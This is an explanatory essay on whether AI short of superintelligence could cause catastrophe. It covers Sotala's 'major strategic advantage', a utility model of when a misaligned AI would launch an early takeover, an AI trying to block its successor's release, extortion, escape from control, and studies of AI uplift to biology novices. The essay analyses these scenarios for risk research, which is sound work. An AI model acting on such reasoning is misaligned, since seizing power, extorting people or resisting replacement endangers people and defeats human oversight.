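# Whether AI could cause catastrophe before superintelligence, and whether one developer's failure would be enough

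## Superintelligence, catastrophe and the argument in outline

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of human society as a whole. Much of the debate about it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Two claims often appear together in that debate. The first is that systems well short of superintelligence could already cause a catastrophe. The second is that a single failed attempt at building a powerful AI could be impossible to recover from, so one developer's mistake might be enough. People tend to treat both claims as a single reason for developing AI more cautiously, although they rest on different grounds. How plausible each claim is depends a good deal on how "superintelligence" and "catastrophe" are defined.

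### From narrow AI to superintelligence

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human thinking, notes that this definition leaves open how the system works and whether it is conscious. The definition does require breadth, so Bostrom uses a separate term, "domain-specific" superintelligence, for a program that vastly outperforms people in one field but is useless outside it. Examples are Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi.

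Such programs are extreme cases of narrow AI, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as a system that performs a single function at human level or better but cannot adapt to new goals and settings. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use the term for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a higher standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Tests do not settle the matter either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks shows generality only across those tasks, and that whoever announces AGI usually picks them.

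AI systems between narrow tools and superintelligence vary widely. Morris and colleagues (2023) score them separately on depth and breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the depth scale runs from "emerging" (as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult) up to "superhuman" (better than every human). The breadth scale had only two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five of them. Their objection matters here because most of the systems in dispute are neither narrow nor fully general. These systems match or beat experts in several fields but fail at things an office worker does without thinking. Any AI that is not both superhuman and fully general is a pre-superintelligent system, whether it is a chess program or an agent that writes software for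 days on end.

Writers also define superintelligence differently. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI risk for two decades, defines it as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and is perhaps ten times faster. A machine as good as a human expert at nearly everything would not meet that standard. The higher the bar, the easier it is to believe that an AI below it could do enormous damage. Bostrom's definition compares the machine with humans rather than with whole research fields, so it leaves a smaller range of AI below the bar and makes it harder to establish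 that AI could cause catastrophe before superintelligence.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The best systems are superhuman in parts of mathematics and can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they do not surpass people in everything. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. AI also helped translate the 500,000 lines of code behind Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in under two weeks. Another system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted fixes.

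OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability on its own scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Researchers describe AI's profile of abilities as "jagged". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 per cent on a framework covering ten areas of human cognition, against 27 per cent for GPT-4, a 2023 model. AI models did well on that framework in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge, and badly in long-term memory and speed. These scores are old for the field, but the unevenness remains. Genewein and colleagues still judge current models superhuman in many respects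 but not yet general enough to count as AGI, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. So AI is unlikely to reach human level in all its abilities at the same time, and a dangerous ability may arrive years before a general one.

### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A catastrophe is serious harm to human society on a global scale, from which recovery may still be possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if it also left the survivors unable to rebuild.

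The literature does not always distinguish catastrophic from existential risk. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical survey of the main arguments, uses "catastrophic risk" for both globally devastating harm and threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the two and divides existential risk into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Unlike extinction or collapse, disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. People could hand over one decision after another to AI systems, live comfortably, and eventually find that they had no realistic way to regain control.

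An argument that AI will cause extinction has to prove more than an argument that it will cause catastrophe. Human populations are scattered and live in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that an argument for extinction must explain separately why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not show that they would.

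Legislators and companies set the threshold for "catastrophic" far lower, and their thresholds differ. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, imposes duties on frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models of their time. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of the developer's control. An earlier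 draft of the bill set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company tests models for dangerous abilities, sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Before OpenAI tracks a capability closely, it also considers whether the harm would be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI uses the lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion as well, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI warns there that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The higher threshold could also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August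 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

An AI-assisted cyberattack that had no meaningful human oversight, destroyed $5 billion of property and killed nobody would be catastrophic under California law. It would fall far short of severe harm by OpenAI's 2025 measure, and it would not be a catastrophe in the global sense. The claim that today's AI could cause a catastrophe is therefore modest if it means harm on the scale of a bad industrial accident. The argument for caution concerns the startling claim that today's AI could cause far greater harm.

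### Misalignment, accident and misuse

AI can cause harm through misuse, accident or misalignment. Each calls for different remedies, and none requires the AI to be conscious or hostile. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI's help, and the system may be working exactly as its developers intended. An accident is harm that nobody wanted, caused by a design error, a malfunction or careless operation, as when self-driving cars have killed pedestrians. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. Bales and colleagues describe two ways training can cause misalignment. In reward misspecification, developers accidentally reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect them instead of racing. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is sound, but the system learns a habit that suits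 only the training environment. A program that learned to gather shields as protection against monsters kept gathering them where there were no monsters. Misalignment is also a sort of accident from the developer's side, but a misaligned system may be highly competent and may pursue its aim against people who try to correct it. The extreme case is loss of control, which OpenAI defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

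### The argument in outline

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some level of capability below superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers cannot yet make systems with that capability reliably safe.
3. Some failures of such systems would be irretrievable: nobody could correct them afterwards, because the damage would be permanent or the means of correction would be gone.
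4. Several developers are building such systems, and a failure by any one of them could be enough.
5. Therefore developers and governments have reason to proceed with caution.

The premise about capability concerns what would be enough to cause catastrophe, not how likely that is. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, argues that narrow expertise in one dangerous domain can be enough for disaster. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains an example. The company reckons that millions of deaths could follow if a model could enable an expert to develop a new biological threat on a par with the most dangerous known agents. A model could have that ability while being mediocre at most other things. A broader version of the premise concerns AI systems acting on their own, which might gain what the researcher Kaj Sotala calls a major strategic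 advantage, enough to endanger society but not to take it over. One version could be true without the other. Transformer holds that loss of control, unlike misuse, does depend on general AI. Sienicki and Sienicki disagree, at least in part, because they think more limited systems can become hard to control once people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

The premise about safety includes the word "reliably" because developers cannot yet show in advance, to the standard that such stakes demand, that a given AI system will not misbehave, even if AI systems do not usually do so. Other hazardous industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptably low. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as something to aspire to, but hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation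 or nuclear power.

An existential catastrophe is irretrievable by definition. The premise about irretrievable failure adds that a developer's failure could lead to one, or to a less severe outcome that still could not be repaired. MIRI puts the idea most sharply with the phrase "first critical try", meaning the first occasion on which a failure would be too severe to allow another attempt.

Each additional developer adds another chance of failure, and one company's precautions do not bind its rivals. Falling costs may increase the number of developers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

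None of the premises includes a probability, and estimates of the risk differ widely. Bales and colleagues cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent, and David Thorstad, who doubts that the risk is even that high. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene forcefully. People with any of these estimates can accept the conclusion, because "caution" can mean anything from more careful testing to a complete halt. How much caution is justified also depends on what would be lost through delay, which the premises do not cover.

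The claim about capability and the claim about a single failure are independent. Someone may believe that a model with expert knowledge of pathogens could help a terrorist kill millions, but that humanity would recover, tighten its rules and prevent a repetition. Someone else could coherently reject the claim about capability and accept the claim about a single failure. MIRI's case for a first critical try concerns superintelligence, which it contrasts with lower, "passively safe" levels of capability at which many of the relevant problems do not yet appear. On such grounds, one could hold that nothing short of superintelligence threatens the world, and still expect humanity not to recover from the first failure with a superintelligence. The argument would then omit the premise about capability, and "such systems" in the later premises would mean superintelligent ones.

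## How much capability an AI needs to cause a catastrophe

Discussions of AI risk often start with an AI that could conquer the world. In 2014, Bostrom called this ability a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technology and other strengths sufficient for complete world domination. If only an AI with this advantage were dangerous, the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe before superintelligence would be doubtful, because it is hard to picture an AI that could overpower every government on Earth without being superintelligent.

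*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019; published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024) argues that world domination is the wrong test for whether an AI can cause a catastrophe. Sotala gives the example of an AI that sets out to destroy human civilisation, kills a large part of humanity, and is itself destroyed in the process. This AI would not have had a decisive advantage by Bostrom's definition, because it never dominated the world, but it would still have caused a catastrophe.

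### Major and decisive strategic advantage

Sotala therefore proposes a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough technological or other superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. "Catastrophic" here means serious damage to human well-being across the globe and at least ten million deaths. Saying that an AI could reach even this lower threshold is still a strong claim, since ten million is 200,000 times the 50 casualties in California's law.

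Researchers concentrated on decisive advantage because safeguards that could contain an AI capable of taking over the world would most likely contain a weaker one too, so planning for the worst case seemed prudent. Sotala accepts this but sees two drawbacks. People who believe that no AI will ever gain a decisive advantage may dismiss most safety work too. Some defences might also prevent a takeover but not a catastrophe. For example, if no single network connects the world's armed forces, an AI may be unable to seize them all, but that would not prevent an epidemic.

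Sotala thinks an AI is much more likely to gain a major advantage than a decisive one. A major advantage must be at least as likely, since any AI able to conquer the world could also wreck it, but "much" is Sotala's judgement. Sotala's blog post about the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, explains that one kind of disaster could also lead to the other. Even if people switched off an AI that had killed tens of millions, the damage could weaken institutions and make it harder for governments to coordinate or plan ahead. The next AI project to go wrong would then meet less resistance.

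### One dangerous ability may be enough

Bostrom's argument, as Sotala reconstructs it, is that a general AI could become superintelligent and a superintelligence could take over the world. Superintelligence matters in this argument only because it brings the abilities that a takeover requires. An AI with those abilities would be just as dangerous even if it were bad at most other things. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and discusses three that could do major damage (social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare), though there are no doubt others.

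An AI may need to excel in only one field to cause a catastrophe, because harm depends on whether its offensive ability in a field exceeds the defences there. An AI that could create and spread a disease faster than health services could respond would be just as dangerous if it could not run a company. The AI would have to excel only in the dimensions of intelligence that do damage, which is also a reply to critics who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions.

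The level of skill that makes an AI dangerous is therefore not fixed. Sotala points out that how good an AI would have to be at biological warfare to cause a catastrophe depends on how good the world is at biological defence. A once dangerous model could become fairly harmless if defences improve, or the reverse if they are neglected.

A crucial capability can also bring others with it. An AI skilled at manipulation could recruit people who have the laboratory or military skills it lacks, and one skilled at hacking could gather compromising information for blackmail. Similarly, *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, suggests that an AI with strong research skills might build social skills for itself. The guide lists "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world, including social manipulation, intelligence amplification (making itself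 smarter) and strategising (pursuing distant goals against opposition). Sotala's three examples include neither of the last two, which makes sense given the lower bar. An AI that wants to rule has to outmanoeuvre its opponents for a long time, but it may not need to do so just to cause enormous damage.

Human history is the best evidence that causing a catastrophe doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. The Soviet Union could produce about 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. Sotala infers that the people in charge have so far avoided such disasters because of their values, not because they lacked the intelligence to cause them.

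That seems right, but a state had given these people weapons, factories and staff. Their example shows that human intelligence is enough for someone with that kind of access, but not that skill in one field would be enough for an AI that starts with only an internet connection. Such an AI would have to gain access or be skilled enough to need less of it. *AI and Cheap Weapons* raises the second possibility, suggesting that AI with superhuman skill only in biological or robotic engineering could contribute to cheap superweapons.

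How far the first dangerous AI falls short of superintelligence will depend on how gradually AI improves. If developers improve their systems in small steps, the first one able to cause a catastrophe will be only just able to. Humans may be a precedent, since the first species to build a technological civilisation did not have to be much cleverer than the minimum required. But AI progress can also come in leaps, as when a new model uses several times the computing power of the last. A big enough leap could take AI from being unable to cause a catastrophe to being nearly superintelligent, leaving hardly any period in which weaker systems were the main danger.

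### Why a misaligned AI might act early

An AI that could do great damage might have nothing to gain from it. In the usual story, a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people only once it can be confident of winning. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. If the story is right, people have little to fear from a misaligned AI that has a major advantage but can't yet be confident of winning, because it will keep cooperating.

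Sotala thinks such an AI might not wait, and uses a simple model that Carl Shulman published in 2010 to explain why. Let P be the AI's estimate of its chance of success if it acts against people, and let U stand for how well an outcome serves its goals. To say that an AI "expects" or "prefers" something is shorthand for how it ranks outcomes and implies no feelings. A rational AI then acts if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

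Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of success that would be worth taking:

P > [U(cooperation) − U(failure)] / [U(success) − U(failure)].

The argument does not require P to be high. Suppose, for illustration, that full realisation of the AI's goals scores 1 and complete failure scores 0, and that the AI has a 10 per cent chance of realising its goals if it waits and a 20 per cent chance if it acts now. Since 0.2 is greater than 0.1, it acts, even though it expects to fail. Four in five such attempts would fail, and some of those failures would be destructive.

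Competition is one reason waiting would offer so little. Suppose the AI would have a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if it waited and nobody interfered, but there is a five-in-six chance that a rival AI will get there first and shut it out. Its chance of succeeding by waiting is then only one sixth of 60 per cent, or 10 per cent. Without the rival, the same AI would have preferred to wait. A lasting monopoly on advanced AI would remove this pressure, but Sotala thought one relatively unlikely in a 2016 post on the number of AIs (*AI risk model*), because competition in the field was so fierce.

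Suppose that a quarter of failed takeover attempts do catastrophic damage before people stop them. If an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, a catastrophe without a takeover is as likely as a takeover, because a quarter of the remaining 80 per cent is also 20 per cent. A more desperate AI, with a 2 per cent chance of success if it acts and a 1 per cent chance if it waits, would still act. A catastrophe without a takeover would then be about twelve times as likely as a takeover. That ratio is probably too high, since a weaker AI would also be worse at doing damage. Still, early action would make catastrophes more common relative to takeovers, which is why the lower bar matters. Sotala calls one version of this scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many half-capable systems break away from human control because each calculates that another may be ahead of it, and they do catastrophic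 damage before people contain them.

The prospect of replacement could have the same effect as a rival. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First aka. Deadly pre-Superintelligence*, a post by the user yrimon on the forum LessWrong, points out that an AI can have an alignment problem of its own. Until it knows how to build a successor that shares its goals, every more capable AI threatens those goals, including the next version from the same company. It might therefore try desperately to prevent that version's release, even by means that would probably fail. In the post's mild example, a model tries to persuade all its users to ask their politicians to stop its successor. yrimon would treat such an event as an urgent warning.

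An AI with only a major advantage could pursue goals short of taking over the world, such as threatening limited harm to extort resources, or securing enough independence to resist a takeover by a stronger AI. Sotala lists circumstances in which this might be rational: the AI believes that nobody can trace it, it has allies who would protect it, it controls an organisation that nobody can attack without huge collateral damage, or stronger AIs are already causing so much trouble that it seems too minor to retaliate against.

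An AI that relies on the human economy for electricity and spare parts has less reason to attack, because wrecking that economy would harm the AI too, unless it could choose its targets carefully or rebuild what it destroyed. In the numerical example, if cooperation already achieved half of what the AI wanted, it would not attack with less than a 50 per cent chance of success. Modest or easily satisfied goals therefore make an early attack less likely. An AI facing an imminent threat of destruction would be more likely to attack early. Sotala lists irrationality as a factor both for and against an attack, because it could push an AI either way.

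There are good reasons to doubt that an AI would act early. To do so, it would need goals that persist between conversations and extend beyond its own replacement. Many systems may instead take their goals largely from their current instructions, and yrimon sees no particular reason to expect that to change quickly. One commenter on the post also doubted that an AI would resist further research merely because it was unsure of keeping its goals, and thought that an ordinary assistant might improve itself rapidly without having solved alignment.

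An AI might also lose little by waiting. If a week of self-improvement would raise its chance of success from 99 to almost 100 per cent, it would wait a week. Acting early makes sense only if the threat to the AI is growing faster than its abilities, which is more plausible for a model that cannot improve itself and whose developer is about to retire it.

Moreover, an AI that rates its future prospects at 10 per cent must expect something else to prevail. If it expects people, or AI systems that serve them, to stay in charge, a failed attempt may be the final effort of a side that was already losing, though it could still kill a great many people. If it correctly expects another misaligned AI to win, humanity gains little when the first AI's attempt fails.

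### What a harmful AI needs besides intelligence

A highly capable system with no connection to the outside world can do little harm. Sienicki and Sienicki describe what else helps an AI acting on its own to have large effects. Autonomy is the freedom to choose and carry out steps without a person approving each one. Access means some channel to the world, such as a software tool, a bank account or a person who follows the AI's advice. Persistence means the activity continues over time, for instance because the system has a memory or runs on a schedule. Strategic competence is the ability to foresee how others will react and to change plans when something fails. Safeguards also matter, because a system with all these properties may still do no serious damage if testing, monitoring and intervention work well enough.

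Sienicki and Sienicki write the danger from a misaligned, autonomous AI as a function of all these factors and the degree of misalignment. They leave the function unspecified because nobody knows how to weigh or combine its inputs. They do not intend the factors as a checklist, and some may be unnecessary in a given case. Persistence is unimportant when a single brief action can have lasting consequences, and a disastrous error requires no strategy. In cases of misuse, a human can supply most of what the system lacks. For example, a terrorist with a helpful chatbot supplies the autonomy, the access and the plan, and needs the AI only for knowledge.

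Most of these properties depend on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself. The same model may be harmless in a sealed test environment and dangerous when given passwords and permission to run code. An AI with read-only access to a database cannot corrupt the records, however capable it is. Formal limits on a system's authority are not a reliable guide to what it can do, though. It may have more technical access than anyone intended, and a human reviewer who approves every recommendation without looking closely adds little protection.

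An AI might acquire autonomy and access by escaping from its developers' control, but Sotala gives more attention to the reasons people might have for granting them. One reason is profit. Firms still let algorithms trade despite the risk of losses like those of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software fault. Armed forces have an incentive to let weapons act faster than a person can decide, and some missile-defence systems already give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala also cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that American law may let an AI run a company, because a person could set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement putting an AI in charge, and then withdraw. Other people might release an AI because they think it deserves freedom, because they wrongly believe it is safe, or because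 they are dying and see it as their only hope. An AI could even be in charge while formally confined, if its advice had always been right and no manager dared to go against it.

Autonomy and access therefore look like the easiest of these conditions to meet. Developers build agents to work for long stretches without supervision, and customers connect them to the systems the work requires. It is much less certain whether an AI could outwit determined human opponents and whether safeguards would fail at the critical moment.

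### Objections: extinction and catastrophe

Critics have serious arguments against the idea that AI below superintelligence could be so dangerous, but most of these arguments concern extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki use a formula that helps to show what each one achieves. Where an existential outcome comes with a catastrophe, its probability is

p × (1 − Q),

where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of control. With invented numbers, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 95 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss give an existential risk of 0.5 per cent. An argument that raises Q to 99 per cent cuts this to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe stays at 10 per cent. To weaken the claim about catastrophe, a critic has to lower p. The formula leaves out a gradual loss of control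 that involves no catastrophe.

Some people think only a superintelligence could cause extinction. Nobody of ordinary ability knows how to kill every human being, and an AI of similar ability presumably wouldn't know either. It would have to invent something new, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. But an AI able to do that would also be good enough at AI research to make itself smarter, so by the time it could kill everyone it would be superintelligent, or very nearly.

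This is a good argument, but it relies on two assumptions. One is that an AI that can improve itself will keep doing so until it is superintelligent, though its progress might stall. The other is that no existing technology would be enough, which commenters on yrimon's post doubted. One guessed that an IQ of around 200 might be enough to construct a virus that killed everyone, which would make superintelligence "overkill". Another thought that even less would be enough, because humanity has already built nuclear weapons.

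Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that studies national security, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be harder to bring about than many people believe. RAND examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate interference with the climate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, it found that nuclear war and climate interference were unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics were a greater threat, but that extinction by any route would be extremely difficult to achieve.

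Together these points make extinction by a pre-superintelligent system seem unlikely, though it remains possible through a pandemic. They barely weaken the claim that such a system could cause a catastrophe, because nuclear weapons could kill ten million people without any new invention, and an engineered disease perhaps could too.

**Dependence on people.** Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that AI relies on people for mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and cables. Species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them or altering their environment, and Richards and colleagues think that none of these applies to current AI. An intelligent machine would presumably recognise its dependence and preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their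 oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and robotics advances much more slowly than software.

While AI depends on people, that dependence is probably the best reason to think that a rational AI with long-term goals would not try to kill everyone. It offers less protection against an AI that expects people to delete it next month, or one whose goal does not require its own survival, like the AI in Sotala's example that perishes with its victims. A terrorist using an AI may not care whether chip factories survive. An attack that killed ten million people could also leave the power stations running. Dependence on people therefore considerably weakens the claim that AI could cause extinction, but only slightly weakens the claim that it could cause a catastrophe.

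Richards and colleagues accept the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe before superintelligence, or something close to it. They write that AI could accidentally cause the deaths of many people, "potentially even millions", for example through an automated system for launching nuclear weapons. They consider this more likely with flawed and rather unintelligent systems than with a superintelligence.

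The need for access counts against both claims. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND thought AI could cause considerable devastation, but only if someone programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems, and granted it the power to make decisions. If people withheld these things, a catastrophe caused by an AI acting on its own would become much less likely, whatever its intelligence, and p itself would fall.

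The weakness of this objection is that people who could withhold access have strong reasons to grant it, and an AI with enough skill in hacking or persuasion might obtain some of it without permission. RAND's requirement that someone program the AI to cause devastation also leaves out misalignment. Even so, the objection is a serious problem for anyone who argues from ability alone. A model's high score on a test of biological knowledge or hacking shows that one condition for catastrophe is closer to being met, but the other conditions need separate evidence.

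Richards and colleagues also expect people to see the danger coming. An AI that could manage without humanity would first need automated mines, factories and supply chains, and nobody could build those unnoticed. Each major step would be a "checkpoint", their term for a chance to stop and reconsider. This is reassuring about the risk of extinction from an AI that intends to outlive humanity. Building autonomous weapons of mass destruction would also be a checkpoint, one relevant to catastrophe as well as extinction.

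Other dangerous abilities have far fewer visible signs. Skill at hacking or biology can emerge in a model that looks the same as the previous one from the outside, and customers may already have connected the new model to important systems. Only testing is likely to reveal the change, and tests can miss it. Even when tests find it, a checkpoint helps only if someone acts on the result. For example, Astra was already skilled at hacking when OpenAI announced that it was.

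## People using AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure

An AI acting on its own has to gain access to laboratories, weapons or networks before it can do much damage, but a malicious person may already have that access. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) that this makes people with fairly limited software a nearer danger than any superintelligence.

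Sotos distinguishes an intelligence, which he calls a central system, from the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories, power grids and words. The damage an intelligence can do depends mostly on the peripheral systems. Joseph Stalin used the Soviet security apparatus to kill about a million people in 1937 and 1938, which he could not have done in Switzerland, where he would have had no such apparatus.

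Sotos worries more about a person working with a "savant" than about a new superintelligence, because the superintelligence would at first have only the peripheral systems that already exist, which people control today. "Savant" is his word for software that is superhuman in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that a malicious expert with good biological software could do the same sooner. He thinks savants must come first, because a superintelligence has to excel in every domain, including biology.

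"Must" is too strong, because a general system could become superhuman at biology and at everything else at about the same time. AI has also developed differently from how Sotos expected, since the models that now worry biosecurity experts are mostly general-purpose systems that learned biology along with other subjects. But people can already misuse these models, which fall short of superintelligence, so events have so far followed the order he predicted.

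### How long a civilisation would last

Sotos supports his argument with a formula. Suppose that N people are able to end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability P of doing it in any given year. The chance that one particular person does not do it this year is 1 − P, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − P)^N. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is then

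(1 − P)^(N × y).

The median survival time is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to one half. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

y = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)).

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is roughly 0.693 divided by N × P. With 3,000 people and a one-in-a-million yearly chance for each, N × P is 0.003 and the median is 231 years. With 30,000 people it is 23 years.

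Sotos then adds a superintelligence to the group, assuming that it is no more likely than any other member to end civilisation. This shortens the median by 28 days in a world with 3,000 such people, and by less than seven hours in a world with 30,000. The result depends heavily on that assumption.

Sotos also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5 per cent yearly chance of ending civilisation, equivalent to 50,000 of his molecular biologists. This does not trouble him, because he expects 50,000 people to have the ability to end civilisation before there is a superintelligence that would kill everyone. But if only 3,000 people had that ability, the superintelligence would cut the median time until civilisation ends from 231 years to about 13. Under his formula, superintelligence is unimportant only if a great many people can already end civilisation.

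The value of P is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has measured it, and Sotos picked one in a million for illustration, though he suspects it is too low. The median time to collapse is inversely proportional to P, so at one in a billion, 3,000 people would give a median of 231,000 years. For his larger estimate of N, Sotos counts about 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them could end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the median would be under four years. The chance of getting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026 without a collapse would have been about 14 per cent. Survival is weak evidence, but it suggests that far fewer people have the ability, or that those who have it are much less likely to use it.

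The assumption that everyone has the same P matters less. Sotos shows that, as long as the probabilities are small, someone with three times the usual chance counts as three people. The median depends on the sum of everyone's chances, and one person can account for most of that sum. In 2021, 2,755 people or families had at least $1 billion, an amount Sotos considers as a possible budget for an engineered plague. If each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance, the median would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15 per cent yearly chance, it would be 4.2 years. Finding the few most dangerous people could therefore do more good than limiting the number of capable people.

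It is also doubtful that the 3,000 specialists would act independently, because wars and ideologies influence many people at once. In the extreme case, they would all act in the same years and in no others, and the yearly chance of disaster would be one in a million instead of three in a thousand. A weapon may also take a team to build. The specialists would then form only a few hundred groups, whose members might back out or go to the police. Acting in the same years and needing a team would both lengthen the median time to disaster.

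The formula also keeps N and P constant for centuries, but over a few decades the direction of the trend in risk can matter more than its starting level. If the combined risk starts at 0.3 per cent a year and better defences shrink it by a fiftieth every year, the yearly risks add up to only 0.15 over all future time, and the chance that civilisation ever ends this way is about 14 per cent. The chance of survival never falls to one half, so there is no median survival time. If the risk instead grows by a tenth every year, the median drops from 231 years under constant risk to about 33.

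Sotos's 231 years is therefore not a forecast, and it concerns extinction or the collapse of civilisation. A disaster that killed ten million people would be easier to cause, so N and P would both be larger and the expected wait would be shorter. The formula is still useful for sorting the evidence. AI could raise N by giving more people the necessary skills, and P by making each attempt more likely to succeed. Safeguards and public defences could lower both.

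### What AI adds to a novice's abilities in biology

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI's help than without it. The most alarming results come from written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

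AI can also help untrained people do well on such tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 biology novices. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and most did one longer coding task each. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, they scored lower than the models did alone, so they were not getting all the help the models could have given.

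Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps with the laboratory work. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, without the usual safety filters. They worked independently for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

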